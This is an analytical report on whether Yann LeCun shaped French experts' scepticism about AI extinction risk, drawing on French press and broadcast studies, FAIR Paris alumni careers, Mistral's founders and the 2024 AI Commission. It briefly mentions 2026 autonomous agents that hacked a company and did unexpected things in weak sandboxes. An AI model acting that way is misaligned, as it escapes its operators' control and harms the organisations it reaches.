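LeCun's language has become harsher. In 2016 he called a *Terminator* scenario "immensely improbable". In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that such talk was "complete B.S." Some of the change surely comes from the difference between writing an essay for a learned institution and talking to a reporter. But his expressed confidence rose while AI systems became much more capable, and he hasn't pointed to any new safety result that would explain this.

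LeCun's comparisons with animals changed as well. In 2016 he said machines were not as intelligent as a rat, and in the 2024 interview he said they were not as intelligent as a cat. By October 2026 he was comparing them with ten-year-olds who do chores and teenagers who learn to drive. His main point has not changed, and he still told Manyika that current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world. But he now has to specify the physical world, because in other areas machines are no longer behind rats.

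A more important change concerns autonomy. In 2019 he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task with no way of departing from it. By 2026 he was explaining why autonomous agents had hacked a company. He can no longer use the 2019 argument and has replaced it with the one about sandboxes.

He also said in 2019 that "until we have a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous machines with real intelligence, he and Russell were arguing about the sex of angels. That was reasonable at the time, but he published a design three years later and has since started a company to build it.

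## What studies of the French media show

If LeCun spread scepticism in France, he probably did so largely through newspapers and broadcasters, which reach far more experts than he could have hired or taught. The ideal evidence would be a record of what each person who spoke about AI in the French media over the past decade or so said about extinction. Researchers have instead counted words and names and measured tone. Their results show a good deal about French coverage but less about LeCun.

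### Nine newspapers over ten years

The most useful of these projects comes from the Université de Toulouse. In *Évolution des fréquences et des cooccurrences des entités nommées dans les discours*, Tsimpoukis, Ratinaud and Smyrnaios (2024) analysed 13,769 articles about AI from the French national press. The team's full collection has 13,795 articles that nine newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022, plus 3,599,335 posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook.

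The team searched the newspapers for "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning". They left out the abbreviation "IA" because it would have brought in irrelevant articles. Deep learning is LeCun's field, so this search should find articles about him somewhat better than a search for AI in general would.

They then looked for themes without deciding in advance what the themes were. The method, called descending hierarchical classification, works roughly like this:

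1. A program cuts the articles into short segments and records which words occur in each.
2. It divides the segments into groups with vocabularies as different as possible, and keeps dividing.
3. The researchers read typical segments from each group and work out what they have in common. One group might be about self-driving cars and another about government funding.
4. A statistical test shows which groups are unusually common in a given year.

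To find out who appeared in the coverage, the researchers used spaCy, a software library that identifies the names of people and organisations in text. They linked names that appeared together more than 30 times and drew these links as a network, in which names that often appear in the same articles form clusters.

The choice of newspapers matters a lot here. *Les Échos* supplied 4,078 articles, *La Tribune* 2,827 and *Correspondance économique* 495. All three are business titles, and together they account for about 54 per cent of the collection. *Le Monde* supplied 2,113 and the communist-leaning *L'Humanité* only 268. Anyone who reads mainly the business press will find that it writes mainly about businesses, so some of what the team found about the power of companies was probably settled when they picked the papers. (Only some, because business papers also write more about AI than other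 papers do, and their readers include people who make decisions about it.)

### The letter of 2015

Risk became a theme in the French press in 2015. That year the program found an unusual number of segments about experts' warnings, which the Toulouse team trace to an open letter signed by more than a hundred well-known people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk. Newspapers ran many articles on the letter. They still published little about AI (yearly totals in the collection range from 82 to 2,925 articles), so one widely reported letter could change the overall pattern of coverage.

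The letter was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The danger comes from armies using AI, and most versions of it fall well short of existential risk. French readers' first wide exposure to AI risk was therefore a warning from famous people about killer robots, which is easy to confuse with a warning that robots will decide to kill everyone.

Within months, Hawking and Musk changed what French newspapers wrote about, though neither was French or an AI researcher. It is therefore quite believable that LeCun, a famous Frenchman who does work on AI, could have done the same. But Hawking and Musk came first, and they moved coverage toward alarm. French newspapers had been carrying the warnings since 2015 when LeCun asked, in his Paris essay of February 2016, whether we should be afraid of AI. He was answering a question that others had raised, so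 at most he could have created the French answer to it.

### Whose names appeared

Coverage jumped in 2018, when Macron announced a national AI strategy and the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani published a report on what AI would do to the economy and society. Between 2016 and 2019, coverage of government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55 per cent of the press collection. Coverage of the large American and Chinese technology companies and the international economy made up another 18 per cent.

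The names from those years form four main clusters. The first contains Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Tesla and Huawei, along with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The second contains Macron, the economy minister Bruno Le Maire, Villani and the European institutions. The third contains car makers, and the fourth contains defence and aerospace firms such as Airbus, Thales and Dassault. A small fifth cluster groups *L'Humanité* with the CGT trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. The team conclude that industry and government monopolised the discussion.

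The team does not single out LeCun. This is limited evidence, since they list only the most prominent names, and someone could appear in many articles without making a list that includes the President of the Republic. But it does count against the idea that LeCun was the face of AI in France and everyone else took their cue from him. If any French scientist had that role between 2016 and 2019, it was Villani, and he had it because he had gone into politics and written a report that accompanied a presidential announcement.

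The method also has a weakness that affects everyone on the list, because a program that extracts names does not distinguish people quoted in an article from people the article is about. Musk's name will appear in any story about Tesla, whether or not the reporter quotes him on AI. LeCun, by contrast, is someone reporters call for a brief explanation. Such a person might shape readers' beliefs more than a chief executive named forty times in stories about share prices, but he would be much less prominent in a network of names.

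The dominance of technology companies also doesn't count clearly for or against LeCun's influence, because he worked for one. Facebook's chief AI scientist would easily get a hearing in a press that takes its AI news from Facebook and Google, but that press would have printed plenty of optimism about AI even if he had never joined Facebook.

### What French critics worried about instead

The Toulouse team expected to find some resistance to the companies and the government, and did, mostly over surveillance. Critical articles about actual uses of AI became noticeably more common after Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019. *Libération* quoted a local opposition politician who worried less about the trial than about what would happen when the software was connected to databases.

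From 2020 the newspapers' coverage split along political lines. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix*, on the left and centre-left, came to use similar language about facial recognition, freedoms and regulation. *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune*, on the right and centre-right, wrote more about innovation, economics and national policy. The team measured this split by comparing how often each pair of newspapers used each word across thousands of articles.

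Neither vocabulary includes extinction. The left-leaning papers were alarmed about what a mayor or a police force might soon do with AI. This pattern predates ChatGPT and the public disagreement among the field's founders. Even without any contact with LeCun, a French expert who formed opinions from these newspapers could easily have come to see AI as a political problem about power and liberty, and then found the extinction debate of 2023 rather beside the point.

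From 2016, the team found a theme of apocalyptic scenarios on Facebook, which made up 5.23 per cent of the posts. One post listed an AI takeover alongside nuclear war, zombies, mutants and extraterrestrials. The pages and groups that contributed most to this theme were mainly about mysticism and literature. Between 2020 and 2022, conspiracy theories made up 9.38 per cent of the Facebook material, including a claim that "COVID-19" was code for an international plan of enslavement, with the 1 and the 9 standing for the letters A and I. On X, a cluster of far-right and conspiracy accounts made up 4.36 per cent of the users who posted about AI, compared with 1.71 per cent for a cluster of technology critics and left-leaning users. One post from the conspiracy cluster described the subjection of humanity by AI as part of the "Great Reset" and cited Hawking against it.

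This finding was incidental to the study, but it may be the most relevant one here. On French social media in those years, the idea that AI might subjugate or destroy humanity often appeared alongside conspiracy theories. A scientist who came across it there would have had a reason to dismiss it and an even better reason not to be seen taking it seriously. The common cause account depends on a shared reason of this kind. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has traced what French researchers were reading. The United States also has conspiracy theorists, yet Americans have not agreed about extinction.

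The study's main limitation is that its data predate ChatGPT. The press and X collections stop on 30 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released the chatbot, and the Facebook collection stops on 24 November 2022, six days before the release. The American statement on extinction, LeCun's harshest remarks and nearly all the French interviews on the subject came later. The Toulouse material is good evidence about the conditions in which LeCun's message arrived, but it cannot show what effect the message had.

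### Promise and criticism

Maxime Crépel, of the médialab at Sciences Po, the Paris social science university, collected 45,608 articles from 281 French sources for *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (2023). The articles were published between January 2011 and January 2021. Four people independently labelled 2,000 of them as neutral, critical or promising, and the team trained a classifier on those labels. It classified 8,900 articles as promising and 4,261 as critical, and the remaining 32,447 counted as neutral.

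That is about two promising articles for every critical one, and the real ratio may be higher. When the team checked 200 articles by hand, the classifier was right about 79 per cent of the time, but fewer than half of the articles it put in the rarest category, which appears to be criticism, belonged there. The hand-checked sample had 48 promising articles and 16 critical ones, or three to one. Sixteen articles are not many to generalise from, but the classifier seems to overstate the amount of criticism. Thomas Bertin, who studied how the headlines and opening summaries of French dailies used the phrase "intelligence artificielle", also found more enthusiasm than worry.

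French newspapers were fairly positive about AI throughout LeCun's rise to fame. This fits the amplification account, since an optimist can easily get a hearing in an optimistic press, but it fits the common-cause account equally well.

Tone is a crude measure for this purpose, though, because an article about a biased hiring program and an article about human extinction both count as criticism. There is also no category for risk scepticism, so it isn't obvious how to classify an interview with LeCun. If he told a reporter that AI will amplify human intelligence and that fear of it is silly, a coder would probably mark the article as promising, along with thousands of others about medical scans and chatbots.

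In earlier work on Britain and the United States, Crépel and the sociologist Dominique Cardon drew a finer distinction. They took 29,342 English-language articles from 2015 to 2019, found 2,091 that were critical, and mapped which words occurred together. Of the critical articles, 52 per cent were about algorithms and complained of bias, surveillance and discrimination against particular groups, in the present or close to it. The other 48 per cent were about robots. They used verbs of domination, replacement and destruction, described the victims as humans in general, and gave distant or vague dates. The terms "human extinction" and "superintelligence" belong to this second group.

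The distinction helps in interpreting French experts, because someone can severely criticize algorithms and still dismiss fears about robots. The Toulouse results suggest that by 2020 most of the criticism in the French press was about algorithms. If robots already made up a smaller share of the criticism in France than in English-speaking countries before 2016, LeCun did not cause that difference. The two projects used different searches and methods, so comparing their results cannot show whether this was the case.

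### After ChatGPT

The best French figures for the years since 2022 come from the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), the public archive of French radio and television. In October 2024 it opened data.ina.fr, a website where anyone can see how often broadcasters mention a word, a person or a place. The site launched with five and a half years of material from 20 channels and stations (INA, 2024). It has grown since, and JournalismAI's *Mapping 10 years of French broadcast news* puts the archive behind it at nearly 2 million hours.

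INA (2025) used software to transcribe broadcasts from 16 channels and stations, and found that presenters and guests said "IA" or "intelligence artificielle" seven times as often after the launch of ChatGPT as before. The comparison appears to cover 25 months on either side of the launch. So the French audience for LeCun's remarks on AI grew just as he began to make them more harshly.

The subject is still small despite its sevenfold growth, which started from a low base. Neither term is among the 100 words that INA's software found most often on French television and radio in 2024 or 2025. "Fear" is on both lists, but French broadcasters use the word about many other subjects.

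INA also ranks people. In its list for 2025, INA (2026) put Donald Trump first, Macron second and Musk fifteenth. It attributes Musk's arrival in the top twenty to his political role in the United States. No AI researcher is on the list, which is hardly surprising when Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, only just entered it at eighteenth. The ranking doesn't measure who is prominent in the much smaller set of programmes about AI.

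The twentieth name is Charles de Gaulle, who died in 1970. INA explains that its software often confuses the general with the aircraft carrier named after him. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that these tools only register that someone said a name. A human listener has to determine whether the name refers to a person at all, and if so, whether that person was in the studio or agreed with the other speakers.

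None of these counts, from before or after ChatGPT, records what speakers think about extinction. A researcher could fill this gap without much difficulty by taking a random sample of French broadcasts and articles about AI since 2022 and recording who spoke, what their job was, whether extinction came up, what they said about it and whether anyone disagreed. A few hundred items would probably be enough to show whether LeCun made a twentieth of the sceptical remarks or half of them. The researcher could also compare other sceptics' wording with his 2016 essay to learn whether they were borrowing from him.

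### LeCun's own appearances

LeCun's French appearances run from the Collège de France in February 2016 to the VivaTech technology fair in Paris in June 2026 and Sciences Po that September. In between, he gave interviews to France Inter, *Le Monde* and *Le Point*. These appearances show that he had regular access to French audiences over ten years, but not that he had more access than other people, because the list covers only him.

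The occasions also differ in how much influence they could have had. The Collège de France gave LeCun about as strong an introduction as a scientist can get, and a lecture course has no second speaker to object. The Collège also included his essay in the press kit, giving journalists his opinion on extinction as background on a subject many of them were only starting to cover. This would be a sensible place to look for the point at which his view entered French journalism.

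By late 2026, LeCun's view could appear in a quite different setting. The French article on Alexandr Wang's prediction of superintelligence also carried LeCun's retort about driving, but the headline featured Wang. Coverage that presents LeCun's view as one side of a quarrel is much less likely to settle the matter for readers than a lecture from a professor at the Collège.

French broadcasters also cover the subject without LeCun. In February 2025 he was absent from a discussion on the public station France Culture about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Programmes without him are the ones to examine because any scepticism in them can't be attributed to his presence, although a guest may have read him. A single programme is still weak evidence either way.

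That same month France Inter, the most prominent public station, devoted a whole day to AI. Radio France's *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025), the press release for the day, opens with the promises and challenges of AI "from medicine to ecology", as well as in journalism and ethics, then covers American and Chinese competition and Europe's wish to lead in responsible technology. This introduction does not mention extinction. The station chose 10 February to coincide with the international AI summit that France was hosting at the Grand Palais in Paris, much as the newspapers of 2018 had followed Macron's strategy and Villani's report. An editor who plans a day of radio around a government summit will tend to pick up the summit's subjects, and can leave out extinction without having heard LeCun's reasons for dismissing it.

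## What researchers from Meta's Paris laboratory have said and done

Most French researchers could hear LeCun only on the radio or in a lecture hall, but those at FAIR Paris worked in a laboratory he had founded. Many of them arrived as students, when people pick up opinions about their field along with its methods. If LeCun created French scepticism about extinction fears anywhere, he probably did it there. Former members have founded some of the best-known AI organisations in France, so any opinions they formed at the laboratory could have spread well beyond Meta.

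### How FAIR Paris trained people

The laboratory employed staff researchers and engineers, and it took doctoral students under CIFRE, a French scheme that dates from 1981. The student works at a company, the state subsidises the post, and a university or public institute co-supervises the doctorate. The contract lasts three years, according to Meta's recruitment page *FAIR Paris*, which also advertises internships of at least twelve weeks for master's students.

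Meta's job advertisement *PhD Student, AI* lists PSL and Sorbonne University in Paris among the partners, along with Inria and the CNRS, the national research centre. An academic at the partner institution and a research scientist at FAIR jointly supervise each student, and Meta expects the work to be open science and open source.

Doctoral students at FAIR Paris had an academic supervisor as well as a corporate one, and LeCun lived in New York. He may have supervised some students himself. Any influence he had on the others presumably came through the Paris staff, or through the same talks and posts that reached everyone else.

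*Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), by the French economics consultancy Asterès, is the fullest count of people who passed through the laboratory. Meta paid for the work, though Asterès says it kept full independence. Asterès looked up 123 people on LinkedIn, and its figures describe where they were in about April 2025, ten years after the laboratory opened.

| How they joined | People | Still at Meta | Working elsewhere |
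|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researchers and engineers | 59 | 50 | 9 |
| Doctoral students who had finished | 42 | 16 | 26 |
| Doctoral students still writing | 22 | | |

Asterès says that about ten students finish each year, but its total of 42 theses works out to six a year over the seven years from 2018, when the first three-year contracts would have ended. The share of staff who stayed, 85 per cent, may also be too high, because Asterès checked its list with current FAIR members, who would more easily remember a current colleague than someone who left in 2017.

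However, FAIR Paris took in only roughly a dozen people a year, and by 2025 only 35 of those who had finished their training worked outside Meta. LeCun therefore can't have shaped a large share of French expert opinion by training the experts directly. If the laboratory influenced French opinion, it did so because a few of those 35 became prominent.

Nine of them were at Mistral AI, France's leading maker of language models, six at Google DeepMind's Paris office, three at Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, and three in French public research. Others had gone to Apple, Microsoft, the carmaker Stellantis or the defence company Helsing. Very few had left the country: about 10 per cent of the leavers worked outside France. (Asterès' summary gives 93 per cent as the share of leavers who stayed in Paris, but in the body of the study that is the share of everyone it tracked, including people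 still at Meta, who live in France.)

The laboratory certainly taught its researchers to release their work openly. FAIR released Llama-1, the first of Meta's Llama large language models. It also released DINOv2, an image-recognition model that was downloaded more than nine million times in about a month in early 2025, and FAISS, a search library with 180 outside contributors that other companies have used to build products. A researcher who spent three years there would have seen open release treated as normal. LeCun argues that openness makes AI safer, so this is one way his outlook could have spread without anyone discussing extinction.

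### Mistral's two founders from FAIR Paris

Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind. Lample, Lacroix and Mistral's first employee had been doctoral students and then researchers at FAIR Paris, according to the French version of Asterès' study, *Les trajectoires des chercheurs passés par META FAIR* (2025). Part of the founding team met there.

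In late May 2026 Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said that "very soon in the future, we are probably going to see AGI or superintelligence", according to Gizmodo, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. He hoped such systems might cure cancer, but worried that Europe might not have access to them. In that case, he said, one could only imagine how bad things would be.

Lample disagrees with LeCun about timing about as much as a French AI executive can. Imperatrice reported that LeCun was still mocking the word "superintelligence" in November 2026. Lample did not say what kind of system he had in mind, but his company trains language models, which LeCun considers a dead end.

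The disagreement is good evidence against the simplest version of the origin account, in which people at FAIR Paris absorbed all of LeCun's views together. His doubts about language models are more distinctive than his doubts about extinction, and he has argued for them in far more technical detail. If Lample spent years in LeCun's laboratory without adopting the view LeCun cared most about as a scientist, there is less reason to assume that researchers there adopted his view on extinction. This evidence is weaker because LeCun published his alternative design only in 2022, late in Lample's time at Meta, and because Lample now has a company whose value depends on language models getting much better.

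His remark does not show whether he is sceptical of AI risk. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and wants Europe to own some could think it harmless, or could think it dangerous and want Europeans to have some control over it. Both positions are common among people who build these systems.

Lacroix, the chief technology officer, is no easier to classify. At a conference in Aspen in June 2026, he said that Europe has no equivalent of the American chips on which AI runs, and that for now Mistral is "getting control where we can" (Fortune, 2026). His remarks concerned industrial dependence, and the fact that he didn't mention human extinction at a session about chips is not evidence that he is sceptical of the risk.

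### Kyutai and AMI Labs

Three of Kyutai's six founders came from FAIR Paris. Kyutai does open AI research and has no shareholders, so its founders' views are more useful here than those of Mistral's founders, because a sceptical remark about extinction risk would be hard to explain as a sales pitch. Kyutai's commitment to openness shows that its founders share LeCun's preference for open research, but not what they think about extinction. People with any view on extinction could publish everything because they believe in science or because they fear what a few companies would do in secret.

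AMI Labs is the least useful employer for testing whether LeCun changed anyone's mind, because its staff would probably agree with him more than average even if he had never persuaded anyone. They joined a company he chairs to build the world models he has advocated for years, and his views on extinction had been public for a decade. In June 2026 he told CNBC that the AI industry could face a "big bubble explosion" if companies don't cut costs fast enough, according to Fortune (2026), so joining him also meant betting against much of that industry.

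Still, someone can agree with LeCun about world models without sharing his view of the danger. An engineer might join AMI Labs because LeCun promises guardrails that apply to every decision, which would appeal most to somebody who thinks machines without them could be lethal. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has a link to the old laboratory through his previous company, Nabla, a health start-up that a former FAIR Paris engineering manager co-founded in 2018. Asterès collected its data before AMI Labs existed, so its table can't show how many researchers followed LeCun out of Meta.

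### Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind

Mensch never worked at FAIR Paris. He did his doctorate with Inria, joined DeepMind in Paris in late 2020 and left in 2023 to start Mistral, where he is chief executive. He is the most outspoken sceptic among the company's founders and has made his case often.

Mensch put it most directly on 20 February 2026, in an interview with *Le Monde* and France Inter at the AI summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman had just proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for atomic energy, and Dario Amodei had published a long essay on the risks of advanced systems, including biological weapons. Mensch called such warnings "mostly distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said the extreme risks were still science fiction and the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how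 people think and vote. He added that those with the power to exert that influence were the same people who talk about extreme risks.

The first part of this is clearly risk scepticism, though by saying "still" he allows that the risk could stop being science fiction. The rest is an argument about motives and a warning about a danger he evidently takes seriously. He has said that AI assistants could be used for thought control, so a count of French experts "worried about AI" would include him.

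Mensch had been dismissive for some time. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported his comment to the *New York Times* that the American fascination with machines surpassing humans was "very religious". Two years later, his chief scientist was predicting superintelligence very soon. Mensch may have changed his mind in the meantime, or the two founders may disagree.

His arguments overlap with LeCun's mainly where they concern other people's motives. In June 2026 he said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors catching up, and franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) took its headline from his claim that such regulation would entrench monopolies. LeCun had accused the heads of American AI companies of much the same thing in 2023. He may have borrowed the idea from LeCun, but it is a natural suspicion for anybody competing with larger firms, and it is common among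 Americans who show no obvious influence from LeCun. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, telling technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down is purely altruistic.

On other points the two men say different things.

Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026 that one American competitor is very good at "marketing de la peur", the marketing of fear. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), shows that he was answering a question about Anthropic's model Mythos and meant claims about hacking, not extinction. He argued that these abilities had been rising steadily and predictably at every company for six months, and that Mistral's models could find the same software flaws. LeCun, by contrast, thinks frightening people is terrible marketing.

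They also described the runaway agents of 2026 differently, within days of each other. LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what people asked, inside badly built sandboxes. Mensch told CNBC on 29 September that when companies give agents a lot of tools, "they can go and do things that you do not expect", and that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Both blamed the laboratories. But Mensch located part of the problem in the machines' unpredictability, which is closer to what worried people say. (He went on to mention that Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring systems for agents.)

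LeCun and Mensch also disagree about where safeguards belong. LeCun wants them built into the AI system itself, while Mensch treats the model as a neutral tool and leaves them to whoever builds something with it. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, users found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its main rivals' models would not provide. "It was not a mistake", Mensch told a conference run by the start-up news site Sifted. He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as software, and said that the safest approach was to begin with a model that can answer any prompt.

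None of these remarks contains the rat, the amplifier of human intelligence or the missing survival instinct from LeCun's Paris essay. Judging by their wording, Mensch seems to have reached a similar conclusion on his own, or through arguments that many technology executives use.

He does have ties to LeCun, however. As a young researcher, he spent several months at New York University's Courant Institute, where LeCun teaches. He founded his company with two people from LeCun's laboratory, and he and LeCun signed the same letter in support of open source. A strict comparison would need someone with less contact with LeCun, who may be hard to find in French AI.

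### Why a list of famous alumni is not a sample

Suppose someone interviewed 100 people who had worked at FAIR Paris and 400 French AI researchers of the same age and specialism who had not. The numbers below are invented.

| | Sceptical | Not sceptical | Share sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at FAIR Paris | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Never worked there | 160 | 240 | 40% |

People from FAIR Paris are 20 percentage points more likely to be sceptical than outsiders, and this difference needs explaining. Quotations from the laboratory's alumni can't reveal it, because they fill in only the first row of the table and the comparison also needs the second row, which covers outsiders. If 240 of the 400 outsiders had been sceptical, their share would also be 60 per cent and the laboratory would have made no visible difference, but the first row would be the same.

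The gap still would not show that the laboratory changed anyone's mind, because it could have existed before the first group joined. If the interviewer had asked everybody the same question years earlier, 55 per cent of the future FAIR Paris people might already have been sceptical, against 35 per cent of the others. Scepticism would then have risen by five points in both groups, leaving the 20-point gap unchanged. If instead both groups had started at 40 per cent and only the FAIR Paris group had become more sceptical, something at the laboratory would probably have caused the change, though it would still be unclear whether that was LeCun, the other researchers or the employer.

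Fame adds a further distortion. If 60 of 100 researchers at FAIR Paris were sceptics, and 9 of them went on to run companies that reporters call, but only 1 of the other 40 did, a list of the ten famous alumni would be 90 per cent sceptical instead of 60. A skew like this is quite likely, since founders who release open models get a lot of interviews and have good reason to play down catastrophe in them, while alumni who teach at French universities get fewer calls.

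Few cells of the table can be filled with real people. Mensch goes in the lower left-hand cell, as a sceptic who never worked at FAIR Paris. His case shows that a French AI leader could become dismissive without working at the laboratory, but it doesn't show whether working there made dismissiveness more likely. Lample and Lacroix belong in the upper row because they did work there, but their remarks about superintelligence and chips don't place them in either column.

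A fair count would have to look as hard for alumni who fear extinction as for those who laugh at the idea. The obvious people to start with are the six at DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and a former doctoral student who went to OpenAI and then co-founded a voice company, WaveformAI, in Silicon Valley. Their choice of employer doesn't prove that they fear extinction, since Mensch spent nearly three years at DeepMind and came out a sceptic. Asterès traced 101 completed careers from public profiles, and it would not be a large project to write to all of those people and ask what they think of the risk of extinction and what they thought before they joined. Answers from the 66 who were still at Meta would be particularly useful, because hardly any of them are famous.

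### Selection, schooling and money

If such a survey did find a gap, LeCun's influence would have to compete with at least three other explanations.

One possible explanation is that people who feared extinction stayed away from the laboratory, but this filter may have been weaker than it sounds. People choosing a doctorate think about the supervisor, the computers and the salary, and before 2023 many of them had probably never formed an opinion about extinction. Meta's *Fundamental AI Research Scientist, FAIR (PhD)*, an advertisement for a post in Paris, also lists AI safety and the social implications of AI among its research topics. This is only weak evidence that Meta was open to applicants who feared extinction, because "safety" in a company's job advertisement can mean anything from preventing catastrophe to stopping a chatbot from swearing.

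LeCun's departure offers a better way to separate selection from influence. Meta's *Research Program Manager, Academic Relations* (2026), a job advert posted for Paris in June, shows that FAIR was still supervising doctoral students jointly with European universities some months after he left. Students who arrive from 2026 onwards will have the same kind of contract and many of the same supervisors, but LeCun will not be chief scientist. If they are much more worried than earlier students were, his presence may have mattered. The comparison will be imperfect because other things have changed too, and Alexandr Wang, who believes superintelligence is coming, now leads Meta's AI effort.

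The effect of schooling is harder to isolate because nearly everyone had a similar education. Mensch entered École Polytechnique, the most prestigious French engineering school, in 2011, according to the school's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), and Lample was in the same intake. Mensch then took a master's degree in mathematics and machine learning at another elite school before his doctorate with Inria, one of the institutes that share FAIR Paris's students. His credentials are almost indistinguishable from those of the people the laboratory recruited. He is therefore a good comparison for the effect of FAIR Paris, but not for the effect of French education, which he shared with them.

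Mathematical training might make people impatient with arguments about machines that nobody has built. If so, the effect is inconsistent. Lample and Mensch attended Polytechnique in the same years, yet one has predicted superintelligence while the other has compared the American talk about it to religion. LeCun did not attend Polytechnique. A test would need French-educated researchers who went to work in London, Montreal or California. Schooling would look like a real cause if they stayed sceptical while their foreign colleagues grew worried. If they instead drifted towards the opinions of the people around them, schooling would look like a minor cause, and workplaces, including FAIR Paris, would look more important.

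Money is the most visible of the three at Mistral. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry that he, Lample and Lacroix had learned at large American companies that an oligopoly was forming, and had founded Mistral on 28 April 2023 to counter it. He described releasing models openly as a way to decentralise the market and displace established firms. LeCun usually defends openness as good for science and safety. Mensch's much more commercial account suggests that even open release, the practice most likely to have come from FAIR Paris, had acquired a second justification by the time Mistral adopted it.

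Mensch's complaints about regulation follow from the same position. He told the deputies that rules favour big technology companies because only solid companies can bear the cost. Mistral employs five people on compliance, which he called manageable for a company of 1,000 but frightening for a new founder. If the public came to believe that capable open models might end the world, the resulting law would probably fall hardest on companies like his. In October 2026 he announced a technological leap, said that Mistral would catch up with the Americans within months, and played down apocalyptic risks. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) presents all three as a single pitch.

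The dates fit this explanation. Mistral was a month old when the extinction statement came out, so by the time anyone asked its founders about human extinction as a matter of policy, they already had investors. This doesn't mean they are insincere. People who doubt that a technology is dangerous are more likely to start a company selling it, and running the company then gives them a reason not to reconsider.

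Commercial interest explains the founders' policies better than their forecasts do, though. Lample predicts imminent superintelligence and Mensch dismisses extreme risk, but both conclude that Europe should soon have its own powerful models. In a single answer at the inquiry, Mensch said that a rival was exaggerating what AI could do to computer security, then argued that the French army could not possibly let that rival's model scan its code and that France therefore needed to control the technology itself. Because founders can use either fear or reassurance to promote sovereignty, anything Mistral's leaders have said since 2023 is weak evidence of what they believe about extinction, and weaker evidence of where they got those beliefs. A remark that Mensch made at DeepMind, or Lample at Meta, before either had a company to defend, would be better evidence than their later interviews.

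## Government reports and decisions

In September 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed LeCun to the AI Commission, a fifteen-member committee set up to advise the government on generative AI. The Commission finished its work in March 2024. If his rejection of extinction fears ever passed directly into a French government document, the Commission's report is the most likely place to find it.

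### Fifteen people on Fridays

Matignon, the prime minister's office, published the members' names and jobs. The co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an innovation economist who later shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. Matignon listed LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, Arthur Mensch as the founder of Mistral, Joëlle Barral as a scientific director at Google, and Cédric O as a consultant and former digital minister. The members also included Luc Julia, an engineer who writes popular books against AI hype, and Gaël Varoquaux, an Inria researcher who helped create scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The others came mainly from industry, law, public research and the trade unions.

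At a hearing on 26 March 2024, Bouverot described the Commission's work to OPECST, the joint science and technology office of both houses of parliament. According to the record, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), fifteen rapporteurs assisted the members, who heard more than 600 people, consulted about 7,000 members of the public through an app, and met every Friday at the Collège de France, where LeCun had lectured in 2016. They held 23 plenary sessions. LeCun was a member, but his membership doesn't show how many meetings he attended or how much he said.

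The members gave President Macron their report on 13 March 2024. They had adopted it as a majority consensus, so a statement in it does not necessarily reflect the view of LeCun or any other individual member.

*Our AI* (2024), the official English summary of the Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, is mostly about money and industry. It asks for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years and estimates that AI could double French growth for about a decade. It warns that without such an effort France would risk "losing the control of our future". The Commission was thinking of the United States and China, though people who fear extinction use almost the same words about machines.

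### What the members wrote about the end of humanity

The members dismissed the "horror scenarios put forward by some" and wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". The harms they took seriously included stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, breaches of copyright, cyberattacks, disinformation, and the concentration of the technology in a few hands.

The Commission's claim is weaker than its tone suggests, because the word "today's" limits it to current systems. Hinton and Bengio could have accepted it in March 2024 without changing their minds, since they fear later, more capable systems. LeCun's claim covers those systems too, so the Commission committed itself to much less than he does, although its tone favored his side.

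In that passage, the members also didn't mention LeCun's arguments that AI lacks an instinct for self-preservation and that machines are not yet as clever as a rat. They gave no reasons at all, so it is hard to tell whether they borrowed from him.

The full report of the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle has a chapter called "Faut-il avoir peur de l'IA ?" (Should we be afraid of AI?), the question with which LeCun ended his Paris essay. French radio presenters often ask the same question, so its use here is little evidence that he influenced the report. Another chapter is about whether people should prepare for an AI "that's smarter than us". It comes after chapters on art, the quality of information, a possible financial bubble and whether AI's environmental footprint threatens the planet. The members evidently thought superhuman AI was worth discussing but not especially urgent.

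On most subjects the Commission's views can be set beside things LeCun had said before or has said since.

| Subject | The Commission | LeCun | Value as evidence of his influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Today's systems will not cause it | No AI will cause it on its own initiative | Slight: similar tone, different claim |
| Jobs | No mass unemployment, but many jobs will change | AI will displace jobs, a political problem | None: a commonplace |
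| Concentrated power | A systemic risk | AI could serve a few people at the expense of the many | Slight: Aghion had his own reasons |
| Open models | In favour | In favour | Some, though Mensch wanted them too |
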